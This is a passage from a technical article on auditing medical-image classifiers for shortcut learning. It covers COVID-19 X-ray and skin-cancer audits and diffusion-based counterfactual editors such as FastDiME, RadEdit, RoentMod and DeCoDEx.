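About half of the networks' advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) disappeared in the external tests. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a later version of the audit, adds several other networks, including three that other teams had designed for COVID-19. Their AUCs were about 0.95 or higher on images from the same sources as the training data and between 0.57 and 0.80 on external images. DeGrave's team trained all these networks itself from published descriptions, so it audited the published methods rather than the original trained networks.

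Such a drop could also have a cause other than shortcuts. Articles may tend to print X-rays in which the disease is easy to see, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected people have clear lungs. To check this, the team counted Valencia X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The external AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.74. The drop also persisted with simpler models, which some researchers had thought less prone to learning shortcuts.

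Unfamiliar equipment is harder to rule out, but a third dataset in the thesis helps. It kept the positive X-rays from Valencia and replaced the negative ones with images from the same hospitals and the same period. A network trained on it reached an external AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the original Valencia dataset, despite training on about a twentieth as many images. Both networks were tested on the same external images, so unfamiliar equipment cannot easily explain the difference. On images from its own sources, the new network scored only 0.79. The earlier score of 0.995 was due in large part to how the original dataset was put together.

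### What heatmaps and generated images showed

The team made its heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted marker tokens, arrows and notes from published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the strongest highlighting was in the bottom corners, and in another, only the diaphragm stood out.

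Developers of COVID-19 classifiers had also looked at heatmaps, but they usually published one to three of them and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave recommends examining a sample from the whole dataset, which takes a lot of work and some medical knowledge.

A highlighted token is weak evidence on its own that the network uses the token, since the experiments with planted marks showed that heatmaps often highlight conspicuous objects that a network does not use. As a check, the team replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each of 100 X-rays, which changed the output more than replacing random pixels did. The highlighted pixels therefore affected the output as a group, but the check does not show whether the token did so on its own.

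The generated images came from a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images. One generator, G, turns COVID-negative X-rays into images that resemble the positive collection, and another, F, does the reverse. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them. So that the generators do not simply produce an unrelated X-ray, training also penalises the average of

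‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖,

where x is a negative X-ray, y is a positive one, and the bars stand for the total difference between two images, pixel by pixel. An X-ray that goes through both generators should come back unchanged.

To make an X-ray look positive, the generator made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect. It also added or removed tokens and notes and changed the brightness of the borders, which can depend on how the patient was standing. The collections therefore differed in both disease evidence and spurious correlates.

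A CycleGAN learns these differences without using the classifier, so it can pick up features that the classifier doesn't use. To check how far the features overlapped, the team ran the classifiers on the translated images. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for the mixed dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the Valencia dataset. The classifiers nearly always scored the images as the class they had been translated into, so the generators must have altered most of what the classifiers relied on. But these scores do not show how much of the effect came from changes to the lungs and how much from changes to the tokens.

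### Swapping tokens and moving shoulders

The team edited single features by hand to separate the effects of the suspected features. They swapped the marker tokens of a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they copied the patient's shoulders into the top corners, because shoulders tended to sit higher in positive images.

| Edit | Log-odds of COVID-19 | Probability of COVID-19 |
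|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative token | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive token | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% |
| Negative X-ray gets raised shoulders | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% |

Any edit disturbs an image, so the team compared each token edit with 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size. In the positive X-ray, the new token lowered the log-odds by 5.63, more than any random patch did. In the negative X-ray, only four random patches had a larger effect than the token.

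A fall of 5.63 divides the odds by about 280, but even after that the network gave the positive patient a 98.8% probability of COVID-19. Other features, in the lungs or elsewhere, were enough to support the diagnosis. In the negative X-ray, the token alone moved the network from near certainty to roughly even odds.

Heatmaps can miss features that affect a prediction. In the unedited negative X-ray, the position of the shoulders was helping to keep the predicted probability low, but the heatmap did not highlight them until the team had moved them to the corners. The team tried this because the shoulders stood out in the heatmaps of positive X-rays.

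Two or three edited images could be unrepresentative, so the thesis repeats the token swap on 20 randomly chosen X-rays with tokens or other text and the shoulder edit on another 20. In every X-ray, the edit had a larger effect than random patches did on average.

Cropping the X-rays to the central 75%, which removed the tokens, did not improve the external AUC of newly trained networks. DeGrave thinks the networks turned to other shortcuts, such as the size of the lungs relative to the image. Zech and colleagues had likewise found signs of the hospital across most of the X-ray. The result also limits what a developer can learn from an edit, because a new network can do without a feature that was important to an earlier one.

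### How a shortcut can pass an external test

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the new images. DeGrave gives figures for two features that behaved differently, the patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

| Share of X-rays | Mixed: negative source | Mixed: positive source | Valencia: negative source | Valencia: positive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
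| Taken from the front | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Of women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

In the Valencia dataset, a classifier that used only the projection and treated a view from the front as a sign of COVID-19 would have an AUC of 0.77. In the mixed dataset, where the association is reversed, its AUC would be about 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, so an external test would reveal this shortcut.

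External testing would not reveal a classifier's reliance on sex, because men make up a larger share of the COVID-19-positive source than of the negative source in both datasets. A classifier that treated male anatomy as a sign of COVID-19 would therefore perform slightly better on either one. Networks that the team trained to predict sex or projection could recognise these features in unfamiliar X-rays, with external AUCs all about 0.95 or higher.

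DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of COVID-19. About half of the performance disappeared in the external tests, and they attribute part of the rest to shortcuts that worked in both datasets. One of these, the patient's sex, gives an AUC of only about 0.54 by itself. Aspects of the patient's position other than the projection also differed in the same way in both datasets and may have contributed more than sex, but the team did not measure how much. Their estimate of the share due to COVID-19 is rough, because an AUC does not divide neatly into parts.

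### Five skin cancer classifiers

Tokens and shoulders have a definite place in the image. Much of what matters in a photograph of a mole does not, since its colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same spot. For their second audit, published in 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, therefore relied on generated images and on dermatologists to describe them. They examined five classifiers:

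| Classifier | Origin | Intended images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the original data | Dermoscopic and ordinary |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version had approval for use in Europe | Ordinary |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Ordinary |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Ordinary |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

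A dermoscopic image is a magnified view of the skin, taken through an instrument that also shows its deeper layers. The team extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files, so for those apps it audited the networks that the public was using. Developers of some other prominent classifiers declined to share theirs.

The task was to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it. The images were 20,260 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. All five classifiers performed poorly on a third collection of 282 photographs, none of which could have been in their training data. That collection contained more dark skin and rare conditions, but low scores could not show which features had caused the errors.

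### Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration

The team generated its images with Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. This method trains a generator to alter an image until a given classifier returns a chosen output, without changing the classifier.

The method divides the classifier's output into ten ranges, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. The generator receives an image and a target range, and returns an altered image. Its training loss has three parts:

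- The classifier's output for the altered image should be close to the middle of the target range, for example 0.95 for the highest one.
- A discriminator should be unable to tell the altered image from a real one.
- If the generator takes the altered image and aims for the original range, it should recover the original image.

The third part keeps the changes small, and its weight determines how small. After looking at the results, the team lowered this weight from the published method's suggested 100 to 3 so that people could see the changes. The generated images therefore don't show the smallest changes that would flip the diagnosis.

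For each photograph, the generator produces a benign and a malignant version. In one example, Scanoma gave the original an output of 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, the blur appears in both versions, so the dermatologists would not mistake it for a feature the classifier uses.

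Both versions are classifier counterfactuals, not patient counterfactuals.

The team's main change was to the discriminator. In the original method, the discriminator receives the target range as input and compares the altered image with real images that the classifier places in that range. Suppose images with a high output often contain a ruler, which doctors use to measure suspicious moles, but the ruler doesn't affect the output. The discriminator can then identify a generated image by its missing ruler, so the generator learns to add one. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses rulers.

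The new discriminator is not given the target range and compares the altered image with real images of every kind. An image without a ruler can now pass as real, so the generator is no longer rewarded for adding one. The team also adopted a generator similar to CycleGAN's, which reproduced fine details such as hair more accurately.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that, with this change, every feature that differs between the two versions matters to the classifier. That seems slightly too strong, because the altered image still has to look real. If dark moles in the training photographs usually appear on darker skin, a generator that darkens the mole may also have to darken the skin. This dependence is one reason critics say generators can mislead, and it means the findings need separate tests.

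### What two dermatologists saw

The team trained ten generators, one for each combination of the five classifiers and two image collections. Each took between a week and a month to train. Later studies have used diffusion models for similar edits.

Before the reading began, the team discarded pairs in which the two versions did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold, as well as images with visible flaws. An original image stayed in the study only if its generated versions passed for all five classifiers. That left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers. This rule makes the classifiers comparable, but it favours images that are easy to alter convincingly.

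Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had classified as malignant or which classifier the pair belonged to. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and noted every difference they could see. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs each. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list for them to choose from, though they could still add new ones. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, and each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours in total.

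The team assigned a feature a direction if the dermatologists saw more of it in one version at least twice as often as in the other. The main results were:

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical status |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Known sign |
| Atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines) | Towards melanoma in dermoscopic images, for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Known sign |
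| More colours in the mole | Usually towards melanoma | Known sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | No established use |
| Pink tint | Differs between classifiers | No established use |

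The darkness of the mole was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both types of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. All five classifiers therefore seem to have learned a feature that doctors also use. The classifiers differed much more in how they used the surrounding skin, where the same feature could count for melanoma in one classifier and against it in another.

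Some features outside the mole are medically relevant. Sun exposure can cause brown spots and also increases the risk of melanoma, which makes it a confounder. The spots are not disease evidence, but they are informative about the patient's risk. DeGrave cites research in which sun-damaged skin surrounded melanomas more often than benign moles. A pink tint from the lighting has no such connection with the disease.

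ModelDerm was trained only on ordinary photographs, and on dermoscopic images it wrongly treated a darker mole as a sign that the mole was benign. For one melanoma that it missed, the version of the image that it rated malignant had a lighter mole, more redness and less hair on the surrounding skin. When the dermatologists chose the more suspicious version of an image, they agreed with ModelDerm less often than chance would predict.

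Scanoma agreed best with doctors about which of two images looked worse, but other classifiers diagnosed more accurately, so agreement on these comparisons is evidently not the same as diagnostic accuracy.

### Changing the colour of 20,260 images

The team could test the finding about pink tint without a generator. They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to CIELUV, a colour space that stores each pixel's lightness separately from two numbers for its colour. They added the same amount to the colour numbers of every pixel, left the lightness unchanged and converted the images back. Only the colour had changed, so any change in output had to come from it.

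Pinker images made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, which matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. A camera's automatic colour correction makes similar changes, so these classifiers could give different outputs for the same mole photographed with different settings.

The test also showed that how often a feature differs within the pairs is a poor guide to how strongly it affects a classifier's output. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed the most on average, falling by 0.17.

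The team could not test most other findings in this way, because no available technique could reliably add or remove a pigment network without affecting the rest of the mole. Researchers can sometimes change the real object instead of the image. DeGrave describes a study of a skin cancer classifier approved for use in Europe, in which researchers compared its outputs before and after drawing on patients' skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink, and found that the classifier relied partly on the ink. This kind of test gives about the most direct evidence possible for features that a doctor can safely add or wash off.

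### Skin tone, lighting and other limits

Darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference in ordinary photographs, and it always counted towards melanoma. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin and may therefore raise more false alarms for people with dark skin.

The generated images cannot settle this, because a generator may darken the skin in a way that resembles a darker skin tone, a shadow or a shorter exposure, and nothing requires it to separate them. The team tried changing the brightness of real images, but the results varied considerably with the method. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues wrote that their study revealed mechanisms behind the lower accuracy of such classifiers on dark skin. The 2024 thesis makes the more cautious claim that unequal performance might arise in several ways.

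Either explanation would be concerning. Camera makers have often designed exposure and colour settings around light skin, so a classifier that responds only to lighting could still give different results for patients with dark skin.

The method can also miss features. Its generators are similar to a CycleGAN, which has trouble with large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter the size of a mole even if the classifier uses size. Objects that seldom appear in the photographs, such as stitches, are unlikely to appear in the edits. The dermatologists may overlook a pattern that has no name in medicine. They usually agreed on the direction of a feature's effect but not on how often it occurred, so small differences in frequency between classifiers mean little. The method also does not show how features interact, for example whether hair matters only when the mole is pale.

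### Why diffuse features escape heatmaps

DeGrave and colleagues expect that heatmaps would have missed most of the features in their skin audit. One reason is that heatmaps can make a feature spread over many pixels look faint. Suppose a 20-by-20-pixel token and a pink tint across a 224-by-224-pixel image each add 3 to the log-odds. A method whose scores add up to the change in output gives each feature a total of 3, which is 0.0075 for each of the token's 400 pixels and 0.00006 for each of the tint's 50,176. The token is then about 125 times brighter on the map, although both features have the same effect on the diagnosis.

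Overlapping features are also a problem because a dark mole, an irregular pigment network and the photograph's tint within the mole can all produce the same coloured patch in the same place.

The COVID-19 audit had the same difficulty with sex and projection, which affect the whole X-ray. Its heatmaps did not clearly highlight either feature, so the team could show only that networks can recognise both and that both were associated with the diagnosis, not that the COVID-19 classifiers used them. The tokens, by contrast, had a specific location, so the team could edit them and measure the change in output.

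A CycleGAN compares two collections of images, so it can reveal a spurious correlate in a dataset before anyone has trained a classifier. Progressive Exaggeration instead starts from one trained classifier and searches for image changes that affect its output. Only the second method can be expected to distinguish two classifiers that have learned different shortcuts from the same data.

### Two machines of the same model

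People cannot see some diffuse features even when they know the features exist. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, published in June 2026, examines how individual photoacoustic imaging machines mark their images. These machines send laser pulses into the body and record the ultrasound that tissue emits when it absorbs the light. The researchers trained their own classifiers, so unlike an auditor of a finished classifier, they could set the strength of the shortcut.

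The study used images of the calves of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two machines of the same model. One had broken sensors and produced rings of noise. In the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, which left streaks.

After the researchers corrected these faults, most of the visible differences disappeared, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, it reached 0.98 with six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77. The machine was therefore an easy shortcut for any classifier that could benefit from it.

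The researchers varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data to control how much a classifier could benefit from it. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 if one determines the other. If half the people are ill and each machine took half the images, a phi of 0.5 means one machine took the images of 75% of the ill people and 25% of the healthy ones.

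A classifier trained at this strength did well on test images with the same imbalance, but its AUC fell steadily as the imbalance weakened and then reversed. It tended to call people ill if they had been imaged on one machine and healthy if they had been imaged on the other. The bias was already noticeable at a phi of 0.25 (62.5% and 37.5%). Imbalances of that size can easily arise when hospitals treat different kinds of patients, or by chance in a small study.

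Heatmaps were informative here only when compared across classifiers. The researchers averaged each classifier's heatmaps over a balanced test set and subtracted the average for a classifier trained without the correlation. As the shortcut grew stronger, the colour in the resulting maps moved from the middle of the tissue towards noisy areas deep in the leg and above the skin. When the shortcut was at full strength, the colour formed an arc that matched one machine's known noise.

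The researchers also found that even the classifier trained on balanced data had clear information about the machine in its early layers, though this information hardly affected its diagnoses.

The study is limited because the two machines were different versions of the same model, which may explain some of the differences. A transformer learned the same shortcut, so the effect did not depend on the type of network.

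Part of the procedure would work for an existing classifier without any explanation method. An auditor can draw several test sets from the same images, each with a different correlation between machine and disease, and see whether the AUC changes. The auditor must know which machine took each image and have images of both ill and healthy people from every machine. The mixed COVID-19 dataset could not have met the second requirement, because all its positive X-rays came from one source and nearly all its negative ones from the other.

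## Generated images that add or remove one finding

An auditor can swap a marker token by hand, but removing a pacemaker whose wires cross the heart requires filling in the tissue behind them, which image generators can do. Researchers use these generators to add or remove one named feature and then measure how much a classifier's output changes. Unlike in Progressive Exaggeration, they choose the feature in advance. This makes the feature's effect easier to measure, but the method cannot uncover a shortcut that nobody suspected.

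### How a diffusion model edits an X-ray

Most recent editors are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate the noise in each noisy version. After t steps, a pixel with the original value x₀ has the value

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Solving for x₀ gives an estimate of the clean pixel,

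x̄₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε̂) / √ᾱₜ,

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. Suppose x₀ is 0.5, ᾱₜ is 0.64 and the noise happens to be 1. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the clean estimate is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575, which is close but not exact.

To edit an X-ray, the model adds noise but stops before it erases the ribs and the outline of the heart. It then removes the noise step by step, steering each step towards the desired change. The steering can come from a text prompt or from a second classifier, whose gradient indicates how to change the image to make a pacemaker less likely. Adding more noise at the start allows larger changes but preserves less of the original image.

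Weng, Pegios and colleagues developed a classifier-guided image editor called FastDiME in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. An earlier method, DiME, generated a complete clean image at every step so that the guiding classifier had a recognisable input. FastDiME instead uses an estimate of the clean image, x̄₀, which cut the time to edit 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

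FastDiME also confines the edit with a mask that nobody has to draw. About halfway through the denoising, it begins comparing x̄₀ with the original image at each step. Pixels that differ by more than a threshold form the mask M, and the next version of the image is

M × generated image + (1 − M) × original image,

with the matching amount of noise added to the original. The authors call the mask self-optimised because it adapts as the edit proceeds. It suppresses small changes across the image, but if the generator makes a large change in the wrong place, the mask will include that place too.

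### Removing pacemakers, chest drains and rulers

Weng and colleagues tested whether such edits can measure reliance on a shortcut. For each of three diagnoses, they built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained a particular feature, as did 0%, 25% or 50% of the other images, respectively. They trained a disease classifier on each set, then used FastDiME to flip the feature in a balanced set of test images. A separate network that recognised the feature guided the edits.

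| Feature and diagnosis | Diseased training images with the feature | AUC, same mix as training | AUC, balanced images | Average size of change in output | Change after removal | Change after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
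| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, rose with the strength of the shortcut in all three tasks. But it was 0.12 for pacemakers even when the training data gave the classifier no reason to use them, because edits disturb an image in ways that raise the output for some patients and lower it for others. Averaging the signed changes mostly cancels out this disturbance. With pacemakers in 75% of the diseased images, the average size was only slightly above 0.12, while the fall in output after removal was clearly different from zero. An auditor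 with a single finished classifier has no version trained on balanced data for comparison, so the signed changes are safer to use.

The results for drains show how a weak edit can hide a shortcut. Adding a drain raised the most biased classifier's output by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The removals may have been incomplete. FastDiME's edits changed the output of the network that recognises drains by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. A small change in a classifier's diagnostic output therefore does not rule out a shortcut unless the edit has worked.

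A large change shows that the edit affects the classifier. As with the erased marker in the invented example, it does not show whether the feature comes from the disease, or that the pacemaker alone caused the change. Generators learn correlations from their training images just as classifiers do, so an edit that removes a pacemaker could also make the heart look smaller. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the networks that recognise the medical shortcuts only on patients with the disease, so that the presence of the disease could not indicate whether the feature was present.

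### Removing the disease but keeping the drain

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem in chest X-rays. The researchers trained a text-guided diffusion model on 487,680 images. When they used an existing editing method to remove a pneumothorax, it also removed the chest drain.

Their own method uses two masks. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax, and the text prompt guides the generator only there. The keep mask covers the drain, which the method restores after every denoising step. The rest of the image can adjust without guidance from the prompt, which avoids a visible seam around the edit. Limiting the guidance also helps because strong guidance over the whole image, Xia and colleagues warn, can make it look less like a real one.

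Image editing produced 628 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, a combination that occurred only 16 times in the real test set. A classifier trained on data where nearly every X-ray with a drain also showed a pneumothorax was correct for 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, because it still predicted a pneumothorax in most images where only the drain remained.

To check whether the edits had simply failed to remove the disease, the team tested a second classifier, which was trained on other data and could also outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so most of the edited lungs must have looked healthy enough for a better classifier to label them correctly. This smaller drop could come from imperfect edits or, as the team believes, from the second classifier's weaker reliance on drains.

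They repeated the test with COVID-19, removing signs of the disease from the lungs in 2,774 X-rays and leaving the tokens in place. The accuracy of a classifier trained on positive and negative images from different sources fell from 99.1% to 5.5%. A classifier trained on images from a single source scored 74.4% on the real images and 76.0% on the edited ones.

The method needs someone to outline the disease and the features to keep, and it cannot separate features that overlap. Pérez-García and colleagues also say that no generative editor can completely guarantee that it will make no unwanted changes.

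### Changing the projection of an X-ray

Masks help little when the suspected shortcut affects the whole image. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built a generator that takes the projection, the patient's age and sex, and the presence of a pleural effusion as separate inputs. It can change one and hold the others fixed.

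They used it to test classifiers trained at ten levels of bias. At the lowest level, 9.9% of the X-rays taken from the front and 17.9% of those taken from behind showed an effusion. At the highest, the figures were 0.6% and 81.0%. Switching the projection changed the diagnosis in 11% of images at the lowest level and 47% at the highest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was a much weaker sign of the bias.

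The team also flipped, shifted and recoloured the original images slightly, without changing the projection. These edits changed the diagnosis about equally often at every level of bias, so the biased classifiers were responding to something about the projection edit, not just becoming more sensitive to any change.

The projection edit may still have altered the disease. A separate classifier's output matched the original effusion label in only 73% of the switched images, although that classifier also makes mistakes on real X-rays. As with the pacemakers, the increase from one level of bias to the next is more informative than the 11% on its own.

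Holding the projection fixed is suitable for testing the classifier, but not always for estimating what a patient's X-ray would have looked like without an effusion, because some patients would then have had their X-ray taken from behind. Xing and colleagues' generator can either hold the projection fixed or let it change.

### Adding a disease with RoentMod

Many chest X-ray classifiers report several findings at once, and one finding can become a shortcut for another. To test for this, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, added single findings to X-rays that had none. They built their editor from parts of two existing models, without further training. The text encoder and denoising network came from RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text. Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, provided a mode that starts from a partly noised image instead of pure noise. This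 lets a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass" alter a patient's existing X-ray.

A radiology resident and a radiologist read 800 images, made by editing 100 X-rays to add each of eight findings. They considered 93% of the images realistic. They saw six of the findings in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (hernia and lung mass) of the images meant to show them. They saw emphysema in only 76% and lung nodules in only 70%, so the team dropped both from the later experiments.

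The readers also found abnormalities that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show edema (fluid in the lung tissue), which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both. But it appeared in 35% to 50% of the images edited for each of the other findings too.

The team then compared the outputs of four public classifiers before and after each edit. Two came from the software library TorchXRayVision, and the other two, ElixrB and Ark+, are foundation models. Since probability scales differ between classifiers, they converted each output to its percentile among that classifier's outputs for the whole collection.

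All four classifiers' outputs for a given finding also responded to other findings. ElixrB's outputs for pneumonia and edema changed most, with median rises of 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass raised its outputs for the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The TorchXRayVision classifier trained only on NIH images responded less than the one trained on several collections.

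Some of these rises were probably correct. If the generator enlarges the heart while adding a mass, a good classifier should report an enlarged heart. The team excluded images in which readers had noticed an unintended abnormality outside the eight findings, but an enlarged heart is one of the eight, so images with that change could remain. The team therefore reported how often readers saw the findings occur together, as a reference. A higher output for hernia after adding edema is harder to justify, because hernias were not among the frequent unintended additions. Percentiles can also exaggerate a rise. If most patients have a hernia probability near zero, a tiny increase can rank an image above many of them.

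Cooke and colleagues then trained a classifier on X-rays of 20,000 NIH patients and 136,000 generated images. Because a generated image could show more than the requested finding, they used the readers' co-occurrence rates as labels for the other findings. For example, if readers had seen an enlarged heart in 40% of the images for a prompt, the heart label for those images would be 0.4. The table compares this classifier's AUC with that of the TorchXRayVision classifier trained on NIH images.

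| Finding | NIH | CheXpert | PadChest, a Spanish collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | not recorded | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

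The gains were generally smaller in the two external collections, and the AUC for lung masses in PadChest fell slightly. The new classifier responded much less to unrelated findings. However, it tended to score a finding too low when another was present, because the team had added only one finding to each generated image.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing shortcuts. The older classifier came from a public library, so the edited images were not the only difference in training. RoentGen had been trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the generated images also brought in information from a second hospital. On the other hand, the older classifier may have been trained on some of the NIH test images, which would understate the gains in that column.

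### Steering an edit away from a known artefact

When the classifier under examination guides the edit, the edit tends to follow the classifier's shortcut, as in the earlier example where erasing a token was enough to flip the diagnosis. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, wanted images that show the disease instead, so they added a second network that detects the artefact. At each denoising step, the generator lowers

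λ₁ × classifier loss + λ₂ × detector loss + λ₃ × visual difference from the original.

The first term pushes the image towards the opposite diagnosis, and the second penalises changes to the artefact. The weights λ determine which term dominates.

One test of the method used CheXpert X-rays with a black dot added to the centre of most images with an effusion and a minority of the healthy ones. Without the detector, the edits flipped the diagnosis in 90% of cases but left the dot's status unchanged in only 26%. With it, they flipped the diagnosis in every case and left the dot's status unchanged in 98%. In a second dataset, with real medical devices in place of the dot, adding the detector raised the share of images with unchanged device status from 76% to 99%, while the share of flipped diagnoses fell from 97% to 89%.

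This success is a problem for someone auditing the classifier. The classifier recognised 97% of effusions in images with a dot and 2.2% in images without one, so it was relying almost entirely on the dot. But the images made with the detector show fluid appearing or disappearing while the dot stays in place, so a doctor who saw only these images would conclude that the classifier recognises fluid.

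In the invented marker example, removing the opacity while keeping the marker leaves the log-odds at +1.56, so the diagnosis does not flip. This failure is informative because it shows how much the classifier relies on the marker. But a real network takes in thousands of pixels, and a generator can usually find some other way to flip the diagnosis. Fathi and colleagues report minor changes throughout their images, which may have contributed to the flips.

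An auditor should therefore generate the images both with and without the detector. If the unrestricted edits alter the dot, the classifier probably uses it. The restricted edits may be better for retraining. Adding 200 of them to the training data raised accuracy from 8% to 53% for healthy patients with a dot and from 2.2% to 12.1% for effusions without a dot, but lowered it from 97% to 90.6% for effusions with a dot. With real devices, retraining on 600 generated images changed accuracy by only about one percentage point in any group.

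### Checking that nothing else has changed

The simplest check is a null edit, which asks the generator to change nothing and is the same test as the composition score. If the classifier's output changes, the generator caused it. Xing and colleagues found that a generator trained on Stanford X-rays distorted NIH X-rays around the lungs even in null edits. Adapting its image encoder and decoder to the NIH data reduced a standard measure of visual difference from 0.092 to 0.015. Without that adaptation, an auditor could have mistaken the distortion for an effect of the edited feature. A null edit would still not detect a generator that removes a chest drain when asked to remove only the pneumothorax.

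Regions and traits that should stay the same can serve as further controls. Cooke and colleagues report that pixel brightness changed only in the expected part of the X-ray for each finding, which is hard to reconcile with the enlarged hearts that their readers saw. Fathi and colleagues ran a network that predicts sex on the original and edited images, and its output differed by 0.08 on average. RadEdit's keep masks do not guarantee identical pixels in protected areas, because they are applied to a compressed version of the image and decompression can slightly alter those areas.

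Researchers often use another classifier to check whether an edit has worked. *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) removed medical devices with text prompts alone, changing a device classifier's output by 0.845 on average. That is good evidence that the devices were gone, but not that the lungs were unchanged. Measured success also depends on the classifier used. When Xing and colleagues ran six public classifiers on the same edited images, the share of successful effusion edits ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The six largely agreed on which generator was best, so such scores are more useful for comparing generators than for estimating how often one succeeds.

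Expert readers can judge the edits without relying on another network. In a blinded assessment in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), they accepted 224 of 240 edits from a new method and 197 of 240 from RadEdit. But experts cannot rule out changes too faint for people to see. Classifiers can respond to such changes, as happened with the photoacoustic machines, and Cooke and colleagues list this among the limits of their test.

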